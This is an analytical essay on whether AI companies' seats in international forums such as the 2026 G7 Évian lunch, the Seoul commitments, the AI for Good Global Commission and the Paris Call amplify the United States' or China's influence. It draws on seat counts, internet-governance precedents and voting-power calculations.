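# Do AI company seats give the United States and China a double voice in international forums?

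## What mixed forums are and what double representation means

On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), the club of large industrial democracies, held a working lunch on AI with executives of AI companies at Évian-les-Bains, France. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Donald Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and that the host, Emmanuel Macron, sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. The press stayed outside. About a dozen technology chiefs attended, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, and the most powerful of them were from American companies. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), written on the eve of the lunch, notes that a G7 summit had included a formal session with business leaders only once before, when internet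 executives came to Deauville in 2011.

Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that the United States had its president and three cabinet secretaries at the meeting. Several companies under American law also had seats. Chan's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported that Europeans had come to the summit already uneasy about American dominance of the industry. Critics of such meetings suspect *double representation*, in which a state gains influence through its companies' seats as well as its own. Most of the strongest AI companies are American or Chinese, so the suspicion falls mainly on the United States and China. China does not belong to the G7, but the same question arises wherever Chinese companies sit beside Chinese officials.

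### The terms

A *mixed forum* is a meeting, body or declaration in which companies take part in their own name beside governments. An executive who attends as a member of a national delegation speaks for that delegation and does not add a seat. Scholars of the internet use a wider term, multistakeholder governance, which also covers advocacy groups and engineers. *Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015) calls it an "inchoate global institution". About 56 per cent of international organisations gave private actors some form of access in 1990, and more than 90 per cent did two decades later, according to an estimate cited by Daugirdas in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*. Those figures include access for charities and advocacy groups, so the share open to companies may well be lower.

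A *corporate seat* is a company's own place in a mixed forum. A company's *home state* is the state whose law and government have the most power over it, usually the one where it has its headquarters. Altman said at the Évian lunch that OpenAI was an American company and would live under American law. Foreign ownership can create exceptions. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its home state is the United States because Google bought it in 2014.

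A *national champion* is a company that a government favours and protects because it expects the company to serve national aims. The term comes from industrial policy. In the 1960s senior French civil servants adopted some economists' view that size gave firms many advantages, and under Georges Pompidou, president from 1969 to 1974, the government tried to turn leading firms into global players with the state's full help, according to *The Industrial Champion*. The British government had already backed the merger of four companies into Imperial Chemical Industries in 1926, and it pursued the policy further in the 1960s, until Margaret Thatcher's government dropped it, according to the reference site doc.surf. South Korea and Japan also intervened in chosen sectors, though according to a French Treasury paper they aimed to catch up with richer economies, while France wanted to lead. Such policies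 lost favour from the 1980s but never fully disappeared, and in 2019 Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, proposed naming particular German firms as champions.

Every company has a home state, but few are champions in this sense. A government can also act against a company whose success it wants. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the administration objected to the limits the company had placed on the use of its AI. Daugirdas points out that Anthropic was then helping to advance the administration's own AI plan.

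### What a seat can carry

The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, described the companies at Évian as "quasi-diplomatic players", almost level with national leaders. They were almost level in seating and ceremony, but their formal powers were much smaller. Those powers depend on which of four things a seat includes: a vote, a right to speak, a share in drafting and a signature.

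International bodies seldom let businesses vote on decisions, though the International Labour Organization is the best-known exception, with employers' delegates voting beside governments. Businesses are far more often allowed to speak, as the executives were at Évian. They asked for common international standards under American leadership, and the lunch produced no binding commitments, as The Next Web reported.

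Drafting attracts less attention than voting and can matter more. Professional accounting associations from ten countries founded the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes rules for company accounts. By 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards. Their governments could still formally refuse the standards, but the drafters had already settled the text. According to Daugirdas, who draws on the political scientist Walter Mattli, states eventually responded to criticism of this arrangement by creating a Monitoring Board under their own control.

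A signature commits the signer's reputation and lends the text some authority, but it doesn't outweigh anyone else's. Forums often let companies speak without asking them to sign. The G7 leaders issued the joint statement on AI at Évian, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Companies also attended the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, but only 28 countries and the European Union signed its declaration.

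*Voice* is the general word for influence without a vote, exercised by speaking, drafting, supplying expertise or setting the agenda. Most corporate seats in AI forums carry only voice, and what that adds to a state's power is harder to calculate than the effect of an extra vote.

### Three claims in one charge

An accusation of double representation contains three claims:

- Companies of the state hold seats in the forum.
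- Those seats add to the influence on the state's side of the table.
- The companies use that influence for the state.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. A list of participants shows who holds seats, but those seats may add nothing to the home state's influence, because the forum decides nothing or because the state would have prevailed anyway. Companies with real influence may also use it for their own ends. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) interprets the executives' proposals at Évian this way, since a company that sells everywhere wants to avoid a different set of rules in every country. If that is all they wanted, the G7 does not have double representation, though it may have a problem with private power, as people who regard the companies as sovereigns in their own right believe.

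Agreement between a company and its home state does not by itself show why they agree. The company may be following an instruction, seeking a government contract, or simply pursuing an interest it shares with the government. The reason makes little immediate difference to a small country that both oppose, but it matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. Rules that shield a company from government pressure would change its conduct if pressure was the cause, but not if the two interests happened to coincide.

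### The precedent of internet governance

The complaint is older than AI and has also been made about advocacy groups. In the early 2000s, developing countries objected to giving these groups a larger role at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, partly because groups from rich countries would end up with more say than many small member states. The argument about companies took its present form in disputes over the internet.

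Business had a recognised place in internet governance early on. In 2005 a United Nations working group defined internet governance as the development of shared rules "by governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles". The dispute centred on the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit in California that manages the domain name system. ICANN was founded in 1998 and worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce until 2016.

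Madeline Carr, a scholar of international politics, makes the case against this arrangement in *Power Plays in Global Internet Governance* (2015). The Clinton administration, she writes, saw private enterprise as a source of American power after the cold war. It paid for the early internet, then pushed companies to build out the network at their own risk and expected them to lead in governing it. Around the time of NETmundial, a 2014 international meeting in São Paulo, a branch of the International Chamber of Commerce proposed five business representatives for a coordinating committee. All five were Americans. Four came from Facebook, Google, Microsoft and 21st Century Fox, and the fifth was an ICANN consultant. Carr asks why Chinese firms such as Huawei, Baidu and Tencent so rarely appeared in such roles. Because the American companies and Washington had broadly the same interests, she argues,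 the companies served to "aggregate rather than balance" the US government's power.

Carr finds the same bias in the demand that governments keep out of internet governance. The United States had already built its preferences into the system, so this seemingly neutral demand mainly restrained governments that did not share them. One might add that a country with no large internet company had no corporate seat to use instead. Carr takes her idea of power from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist, who held that dominant groups rule largely by consent, by getting others to accept their view of what is normal and reasonable. On this account, a corporate seat can be valuable even without a vote.

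The five nominees Carr cites show that American companies dominated one slate for one committee, and they make the wider pattern plausible. She relies on the history of US policy and the absence of much open conflict to judge whether companies acted for the state. She acknowledges that the interests may only be "so closely aligned as to produce relatively little tension". A dispute in which Google and Washington wanted opposite things would have been a better test, but the article does not include one. Hill (2015) made the stronger claim, in *The True Stakes of Internet Governance*, that American policy-makers used multistakeholder governance for political and economic ends.

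Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, complained in *The Global Governance of the Internet* (2004) that theories of globalisation all dwelt on the decline of state autonomy. He summarised his alternative in a 2007 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, arguing that power over international rules comes from the size of a state's market. In his account, the governments of the largest markets, then the United States and the European Union, write the rules when they agree, and also choose where to write them. Weaker states can block action in a body with universal membership, but the great powers can go elsewhere, including to private actors. His example is ICANN, the private corporation that the US and the EU used to govern the internet because the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, was an awkward place to do it.

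Carr and Drezner both expect strong states to gain from private governance, but they disagree about what a seat contributes. Carr argues that taking part in a forum shapes what the other participants come to accept. Drezner attributes the gain to the market and considers any given forum replaceable. In his view, if the companies lost their seats, Washington would pursue its aims in another body or through bilateral deals. If he is right, double representation results from American power and adds little to it.

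Drezner's later essay *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham* describes how multinational companies can amplify their largest customer's preferences without orders from anybody. They like uniform rules, so they have reason to adopt that customer's preferences. The largest customer need not be the home state, so by this logic an American company that earned most of its money in Europe would amplify the preferences of Brussels.

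Milton Mueller, who has written a history of ICANN, disagreed with Drezner about the internet. In a reply on the Internet Governance Project's site (2007), he argued that ICANN let businesses and civic groups press their views without going through any government. American oversight was real but limited, because companies that had invested in ICANN's procedures would walk out if Washington overruled the results at will. Mueller also noted that private actors had influenced the state, since the Internet Society, an association of engineers and mostly American businesses, had lobbied the US government into leaving key policy decisions to the new corporation.

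Ann Florini, another critic of Drezner, also described companies influencing governments, in this case on trade. According to her reply in Cato Unbound (2007), companies that wanted stronger protection for intellectual property won over American trade negotiators, then persuaded European companies to lobby their own governments, and so got the rules they wanted into a world trade agreement. In cases like this, the company gains a second voice through its government, rather than the government through the company. Other countries still face two representatives pressing one interest, but making the company more independent of its government would not help them.

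### What companies know

The main defence of corporate seats is that companies know things that governments do not. Kirton observed before the Évian lunch that no G7 leader was an expert on AI, and that all of them had been shocked by the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model that had exposed weaknesses in their cybersecurity. Carr accepts that, for the internet, people working at the forefront of a technology have insights that officials cannot easily get elsewhere. The gap is hard to close. Drezner notes that large platforms pay far better than the state, so skilled staff tend to be on the company's side in any negotiation, and some legislators have known too little to ask informed questions.

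The same gap is a reason for caution. Drezner cites political science research which finds that regulation moves closer to firms' preferences as an industry grows more complex. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal concede that regulators may need to listen to technical experts but warn that companies can capture the process. No public has authorised a company to decide on its behalf, and in their view the companies "do not represent anyone but themselves".

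Expertise is a good reason to let companies speak in a forum, and a fair reason to let them help with drafting. It is a poor reason to give them a vote, since governments can learn what companies know without giving them one. It also doesn't answer the charge of double representation, because most of the expertise is in the American and Chinese companies whose seats prompted that charge. A forum that chose its business members only for their expertise in frontier AI would have few from other countries.

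## Which countries' companies sit in AI forums

Organisers of AI forums usually publish who attended or signed, so the corporate seats are easy to count. American companies had at least two-fifths of those seats at every main forum held between November 2023 and November 2026. Chinese companies never had more than three seats, and had none at two of the forums. The two governments were often absent. In 2026, American companies took part without their government more often than with it.

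### The counting rule

A company counts once at each forum that lists it in its own name, whether it attended, joined or signed. It is counted under the country where it has its headquarters, or under its parent's country if it has a foreign parent. Charities, trade associations and international organisations don't count as companies. A state counts as taking part if its government appears in its own right.

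Google DeepMind therefore counts as American. Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of open AI models, is harder to classify. It has French founders and a big Paris office, but its headquarters are in New York, so it also counts as American. Counting it as French would move one signature on the Paris Call, discussed below, from the American column to the French.

Companies that have moved abroad count under the country where they are now based. The consulting firm Accenture has had its legal seat in Dublin since 2009, so it counts as Irish, though much of its business and its chief executive are American. Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company, began in Malaysia but moved to Singapore, so it counts as Singaporean. This rule could mislead if a company moved its headquarters but left its engineers behind, because the government of its former home country would still have power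 over them. Several Chinese founders have moved companies to Singapore in recent years, but none of those companies appears on the lists below.

Seats should be counted by the institution they represent, not by the nationality of the person who holds them. *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026) credits Africa with eight seats, but only four African governments have members on the commission. The African Union and the South African telecoms company MTN bring the total to six. The other two seats belong to the heads of the World Trade Organization and UNESCO, who are Nigerian and Egyptian but answer to all their member states. By the same method, the United States would gain a seat through Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American who heads the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology.

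### The count

| Forum | What companies did | Companies | American | Chinese | US government present? | Chinese government present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Attended | 40 | 20 | At least 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signed | 16 | 9 | 1 | Not open to states | Not open to states |
| Seoul commitments, February 2025 | Signed | 20 | 11 | 3 | Not open to states | Not open to states |
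| G7 lunch at Évian, June 2026 | Attended and spoke | 6 named | 5 | 0 | Yes | No |
| AI for Good Global Commission, July 2026 | Joined as members | 27 | 12 | 1 | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | No seats for companies | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Signed | 10 | 4 | 0 | No | No |

The table leaves out the 2025 Paris and 2026 New Delhi summits, where companies also took part.

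The Bletchley figures come from UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), which counted 40 "industry and related organisations" on the British government's guest list, half of them with headquarters in the United States. Only 34 of the 40 were technology companies. The other six included trade bodies such as techUK, which the counting rule would leave out. UKTN classified companies by headquarters, not ownership, so if it counted Google DeepMind as British, the American total should be 21. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists Google and Google DeepMind as separate guests, so one corporate group had two places. It also lists Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and includes both China and the United States among the governments attending.

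Counting only companies misses some of the extra seats countries had at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official guest list, includes three examples under "Academia and civil society": the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a state institution; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the British government created and funds; and Cohere for AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere.

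Companies signed their own text at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted. The UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about managing the risks of the most capable models. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Two were from South Korea (Naver and Samsung) and two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China.

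The two Emirati signers at the Seoul summit had closer ties to their state than any of the American ones. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, and the chairman of G42 was the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. The concern that a government speaks through a company's seat therefore applied more to the United Arab Emirates at Seoul than to the United States or China, the two countries critics usually name.

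Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai also joined in February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). That raised the number of Chinese companies from one to three, or 15 per cent of the list, the highest Chinese share at any of these forums. Governments could not sign the commitments, but those at the summit issued their own ministerial statement, which the United States joined and China did not.

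France chose the guests for the G7 lunch at Évian. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral AI and several unnamed startups. Five of the six named companies are American. The startups may well have come from a wider range of countries, so the American share of all the companies invited was probably lower than five-sixths.

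Tanner and colleagues also cite a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. American companies' share of seats was below their country's share of computing power at every forum except perhaps Évian, and Chinese companies' share was below their country's at nearly every forum. Two of the forums had no Chinese company, and DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, does not appear at any forum. Anthropic is the only company named at all five mixed forums in the table, and it spent part of 2026 in open conflict with the US Department of Defense.

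### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026 to bring political leaders and executives together in one standing group. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, and its vice-chair is ITU Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin. The commission has 44 members, according to Kagame's website and the full list in ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good*.

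Companies hold 27 of the 44 places. States hold eight, international organisations six, non-profit groups two and a trade association one. The states are Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore and Togo. Three of them sent their president and five sent a minister. The list includes no officials from the United States or China.

Twelve of the companies are American: Amazon, Anthropic, FedEx, Fusion Fund, FYI.AI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Pfizer, Qualcomm, Salesforce and Social Capital. Accenture is counted as Irish because of its address, and counting it as American would make thirteen. Britain, France, India and Switzerland have two companies each. Canada, China, Ireland, Japan, Luxembourg, Singapore and South Africa have one each. China's is ZTE, which makes telecoms equipment.

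Many of these companies use AI more than they make it. Pfizer sells medicines, ArcelorMittal makes steel and the Bel Group makes cheese. The American share is higher among the members best known for AI models, chips or cloud computing. By a rough count there are eight (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Sakana AI), and all but Cohere and Sakana AI are American. OpenAI and Meta have no seat.

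The Commission has little formal power. Its members meet once a year and issue calls to action, which the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page describes as "concise statements of shared priorities coupled with concrete initiatives". The page mentions no voting procedure. As co-chair, Benioff probably has more influence than any ordinary member, because a chair has a large say in what a group discusses. An American executive therefore helps set the agenda of a UN-backed body that has no American official as a member.

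The Commission expects new members to join, and Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* named Saudi Arabia among the participating governments, although no Saudi appears on the list of 44.

### Four positions a country can be in

At any forum a country is in one of four positions:

- **State and company.** Its government has a place and so does at least one of its companies. Double representation in the strict sense can occur only here.
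- **Company only.** The company may stand in for its absent government, but there is no official seat for it to add to.
- **State only.** The country takes part through its government alone, as in ordinary diplomacy.
- **Neither.** Others settle the text without it.

The table below sorts the countries this way. It leaves out the Seoul commitments, which by design put every home state in the company-only position. The last column covers only the United States and China.

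| Forum | State and company | Company only | State only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit | United States, China, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and others | None found | Kenya, Rwanda and others | – |
| G7 lunch at Évian | United States, France | None found | Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom | China |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Singapore | United States, China, Canada, France, India, Ireland, Japan, Luxembourg, South Africa, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo | – |
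| World AI Cooperation Organization | None | None | China and 36 others | United States |
| Paris Call | Canada, France | United States, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom | Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | China |

The Évian row is based on the six named companies. If one of the startups comes from a country listed as "state only", that country could move to "state and company". France also brought in Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries.

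The United States had both government and company representatives at Bletchley and Évian, while China had both only at Bletchley. Singapore is the only country with both on the AI for Good Global Commission, where its digital minister and the head of Grab hold seats. Those two seats out of 44 give Singapore a small advantage over Estonia or Togo, but no noticeable one over the United States, which has twelve companies and no official on the commission.

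Those twelve seats raise a different problem, because a government that stays away makes no promises and answers no questions, but its companies can still influence the result. If they act on its behalf, the government loses very little by staying away. Otherwise, some of the country's businesses are represented but the country as a whole is not.

If a forum is open to every government and all of them attend, no country is represented only by its companies. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first time all 193 member states sat with companies, researchers and civil society. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke at working level. Every company there from a UN member state had its own government present too. Universal membership therefore produces more cases in which a country is represented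 by both its government and its companies, while countries without large AI companies are still represented only by their governments.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the clearest case of American companies taking part without their government. Heads of state and government signed it with chief executives on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups.

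Four of the ten companies are American: Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other six are Black Forest Labs (Germany), Cohere (Canada), Domyn (Italy), Mistral AI (France), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (Britain). Together, the ten companies come from all seven G7 countries and no others. Canada and France were the only G7 governments to sign. The other states that signed were Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, none of which has a company on the list.

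France and Canada were the only countries where both the government and a company signed, the companies being Mistral AI and Cohere. Four American companies signed, but the United States government did not. Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company signed. Governments that did not sign have not necessarily refused, since they may not have been invited or may still be deciding, and the Call remains open to new signers. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not sign either, so the four American signers do not represent the whole American industry.

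France is even better represented when signers other than companies are counted. Two of the civil-society signers, SaferAI and the foreign-policy institute Ifri, are based in Paris. With the government and Mistral AI, that makes four French signatures out of twenty, as many as the United States has. Canada has three, because LawZero, the non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded, is in Montreal. Hosts have an advantage because they know their own companies and institutes and write the invitations. South Korea likewise had two companies among the 16 signers at Seoul, and Mistral AI took part in both of France's 2026 events.

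The signers committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publishing the non-sensitive results. They also promised to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. The governments that would presumably oversee Mistral AI and Cohere have signed the same text, but the US government has not. The promise requires less of the four American companies because their government has set few standards and takes a voluntary approach. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to new models and, as Tanner and colleagues note, expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

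The text may still have been changing when the leaders signed it. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the version from the French president's office, lists "verification" among the areas where the signers want quick results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. Both versions cite earlier work by governments and companies, including the Seoul commitments, the Évian lunch and a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September.

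### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has worked to set up a body where companies have no seats. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" with 29 founding states. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that these include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and that the body is outside the UN system.

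Eight more states soon joined. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signing on 31 July. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists all 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. No G7 country is a member. Sixteen members are in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

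Companies cannot join the organisation, so for now a Chinese company that wants to influence it has to go through a government. According to SESEC's account of the founding agreement, membership is open to any state, and a Council makes the decisions. The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, which leaves out companies. It may also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, which could later allow businesses to take part. One of the organisation's three priorities is to match the supply of AI with demand for it, and that would be hard to do without suppliers.

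In *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance*, an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Xu (2025) praised the original proposal for "its inclusion of corporate voting rights". Xu also described a fund that would draw on royalties from commercial AI. Neither feature appears in SESEC's account of the signed agreement. Negotiators may have dropped them, or they may never have been in the official plan, since the article gave only its author's opinion. If companies had received votes in a body headquartered in Shanghai, the complaint about double representation would have applied to China more directly than it does at any of the mixed forums.

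Beijing can influence the organisation without a corporate seat because it proposed and hosts it and has far more AI capacity than most other members. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". That fits Drezner's view that market size matters more than a place in any particular forum.

The United States also prefers governments as signatories for institutions it creates. Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, and the partners that Tanner and colleagues name are states or the European Union. Companies could discuss supply-chain projects at the summit. Britain, South Korea, France and a UN agency set up the mixed forums; they need the companies' cooperation and have less power to compel it. Some smaller states belong to several camps at once.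 Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica, and its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, took a seat on the AI for Good Global Commission and signed the Shanghai agreement in the same month.

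## When a second seat adds power

Few corporate seats in AI forums carry a vote, but votes are the easiest place to begin because mathematicians can calculate how much power an extra one adds. The calculation also shows how consistently a company would have to obey its home state before its seat doubled that state's power.

### Two measures of voting power

A member with one vote in nine may have more or less than one-ninth of the power. If one shareholder owns 51 per cent of a firm that decides by simple majority, the other shareholders have 49 per cent of the votes but cannot change any decision. The standard measures of voting power therefore count how often a member's vote changes the result.

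The *Banzhaf measure* is the chance that a seat's vote decides the outcome if every other seat votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. It is named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, but Lionel Penrose proposed it first (Felsenthal and Machover 2000, *Annexations and Alliances*).

The *Shapley–Shubik index*, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, instead assumes that members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order, until there are enough votes to pass it. The member whose arrival completes the majority is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal, so the indices of all members add up to 1.

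Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf measure describes power as influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley–Shubik index describes it as the share a member can expect of a prize that the winners divide among themselves. A fund that the winning side could spend on itself would be such a prize. Most of what AI forums discuss is closer to a safety standard that applies to everyone, however they voted, so the Banzhaf measure fits them better.

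Some writers convert the Banzhaf measure into shares that add up to 1, which can mislead. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) discusses the "Bloc Paradox", in which a member's share falls after it takes over another member's vote. The share falls even though the member's influence grows, because the influence of others grows by more. The figures below are therefore probabilities rather than shares.

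### Nine states and two companies

In a forum of nine states that decides by majority, five votes pass a proposal. Each state decides the outcome when the other eight split four against four. Those eight can vote in 256 ways, and 70 of them are even splits, so each state's Banzhaf measure is 70/256, or 0.273.

Now the forum admits two companies whose home state is A, and both always vote as A does. The forum then has 11 seats, and a majority is six. A's bloc has three votes, so it decides the outcome whenever three, four or five of the other eight states vote yes. That happens in 56 + 70 + 56 = 182 of the 256 cases, which gives the bloc a measure of 0.711. Each of the other states falls to 42/256, or 0.164, although each still has its vote. By the Shapley–Shubik index, A rises from 1/9 to 1/3 and each of the others drops from 1/9 to 1/12.

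A gains power only because the companies vote as it tells them to. If they voted independently, each of the 11 seats would have a measure of 252/1,024, or 0.246, and A would be slightly weaker than it was before the companies joined.

The next table keeps the total at 11 seats and enlarges A's bloc one seat at a time.

| Seats in A's bloc | Chance that the bloc decides | Chance that any one other seat decides | Bloc's Shapley–Shubik index |
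|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.246 | 0.246 | 1/11 |
| 2 | 0.492 | 0.219 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 0.711 | 0.164 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.094 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 5/7 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second seat exactly doubles A's Banzhaf measure, because when one voter takes over another's vote, the pair has the sum of their two measures, a general result that Felsenthal and Machover cite. The third seat adds less because it lost some of its power when the first two seats formed a bloc. By the Shapley–Shubik index, the second seat more than doubles A's power, so even in this simple case, whether A's power doubles depends on the measure.

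A large bloc has more power than its share of seats suggests. American companies hold 12 of the 44 seats on the AI for Good Global Commission. If the Commission took majority votes, with those 12 always voting together and the other 32 members voting at random, the bloc would decide about 96 per cent of the votes. The 32 random votes would nearly always split evenly enough for the bloc to determine the result. But a drug company and a chipmaker may want different things, so the figure is only a warning about what could happen if such a body began to vote.

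Seating Chinese companies to balance American ones would make the two powers equal without helping countries that have no companies to seat. Suppose state B also brings two companies that always vote with it, which makes 13 seats and a majority of seven. The voting power of A's bloc falls from 0.711 to 0.492, and that of B's side rises from 0.164 to 0.492. The other seven states stay at 0.164, but by the Shapley–Shubik index their power falls a little further, from 1/12 to 1/14.

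Governments have sought this remedy before. At Yalta in February 1945, the Soviet Union asked for separate seats in the future United Nations for two of its republics, Byelorussia and Ukraine. The United States agreed to support the request, but the White House said in a statement, quoted in Time's *The Tangled Web*, that if the Soviet Union got three votes, "the United States would ask for three votes also". According to Sohn (1946), in *Multiple Representation in International Assemblies*, publication of the deal caused an outcry, the United States gave up its claim, and the founding conference still admitted the two republics.

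Two extra votes help only when the margin is small, so the Soviet Union's extra votes made little difference in lopsided votes. In 1950 the General Assembly voted on a resolution that let it recommend action when a veto had paralysed the Security Council. The UN General Assembly's record of *Uniting for peace* shows that the Soviet Union, Byelorussia and Ukraine all voted no. Only Poland and Czechoslovakia joined them, and the resolution passed easily.

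### When a company does not always obey

Full obedience is an extreme assumption, since a company may follow its home state on some votes, ignore it on others and sometimes deliberately vote against it. Let *q* be the copying rate, the probability that the company votes the same way as its home state because the state wants it to. Let *r* be the probability that it deliberately votes the other way. The rest of the time, with probability 1 − *q* − *r*, it votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no.

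Take 11 seats again, with one such company. The state's influence is the amount by which the chance of a proposal passing rises when the state changes its vote from no to yes. There are three cases:

- If the company copies the state, the state in effect has two votes, and its influence is 0.492.
- If the company opposes the state, the two votes cancel out and the state's influence is 0.
- If the company votes independently, the state has its ordinary influence of 0.246.

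Weighting each case by its probability gives 0.492*q* + 0.246(1 − *q* − *r*), which simplifies to:

**influence = 0.246 × (1 + *q* − *r*)**

A company's seat exactly doubles its state's voice only if the company always copies the state (*q* = 1). A company that copies half the time and never deliberately opposes its state raises the state's influence by half, to 0.369. If it also deliberately opposes the state one time in ten (*r* = 0.1), the state's influence is 0.344. The seat adds nothing when *q* and *r* are equal, and it reduces the state's influence when *r* is larger.

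A state can get almost as much influence from two companies that each copy its vote half the time as from one company that always does. If two such companies are among the 11 seats, and they copy independently of each other and never oppose the state, its influence is about 0.485. A country with many companies therefore needs less control over each of them.

A company can agree with its home state without copying it, so the copying rate differs from the rate of agreement. A company that votes by coin flip will agree with any government half the time, and one with similar interests will agree more often. Suppose a company and its home state vote alike 90 per cent of the time, but would have agreed 80 per cent of the time if the company had been left alone. If the company never deliberately opposes the state, the copying rate is only one-half, because copying half of the time would turn half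 of the expected 20 per cent of disagreements into agreements. To estimate *q*, a researcher needs to know how the company would have voted without the state's influence, which a list of votes does not show.

How often two members vote together can also change over time. Sohn noted that the Byelorussian and Ukrainian delegates at San Francisco generally voted with the Soviet delegation but diverged in a few instances. The British Dominions had changed much more. They followed London quite closely in the early days of the League of Nations, the United Nations' predecessor, but 25 years later they were at times among its "most bitter opponents". A forum that admits members based on how loyal or independent they are now may be wrong about them a generation later.

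All these figures are illustrations. They assume that every seat has one equal vote, nobody abstains, companies and states vote in a single chamber, and the other members vote at random and independently. Felsenthal and Machover defend the last assumption as a "veil of ignorance". Under it, the result describes the power that the rules alone confer, before anyone knows the issues or the alliances. On a real issue, other states lean one way. If each of the eight other states in the first example voted yes with probability 0.7, A alone would decide 13.6 per cent of votes instead of 27.3, and A with two obedient companies would decide 43.7 per cent instead of 71.1, so the companies would still add a great deal to A's power.

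### Consensus

International bodies often decide by consensus instead of by majority. The 57 member states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), for example, decide by consensus, which OSCE rules define as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State". Each state can therefore block a decision alone, and a second seat would not add to that power.

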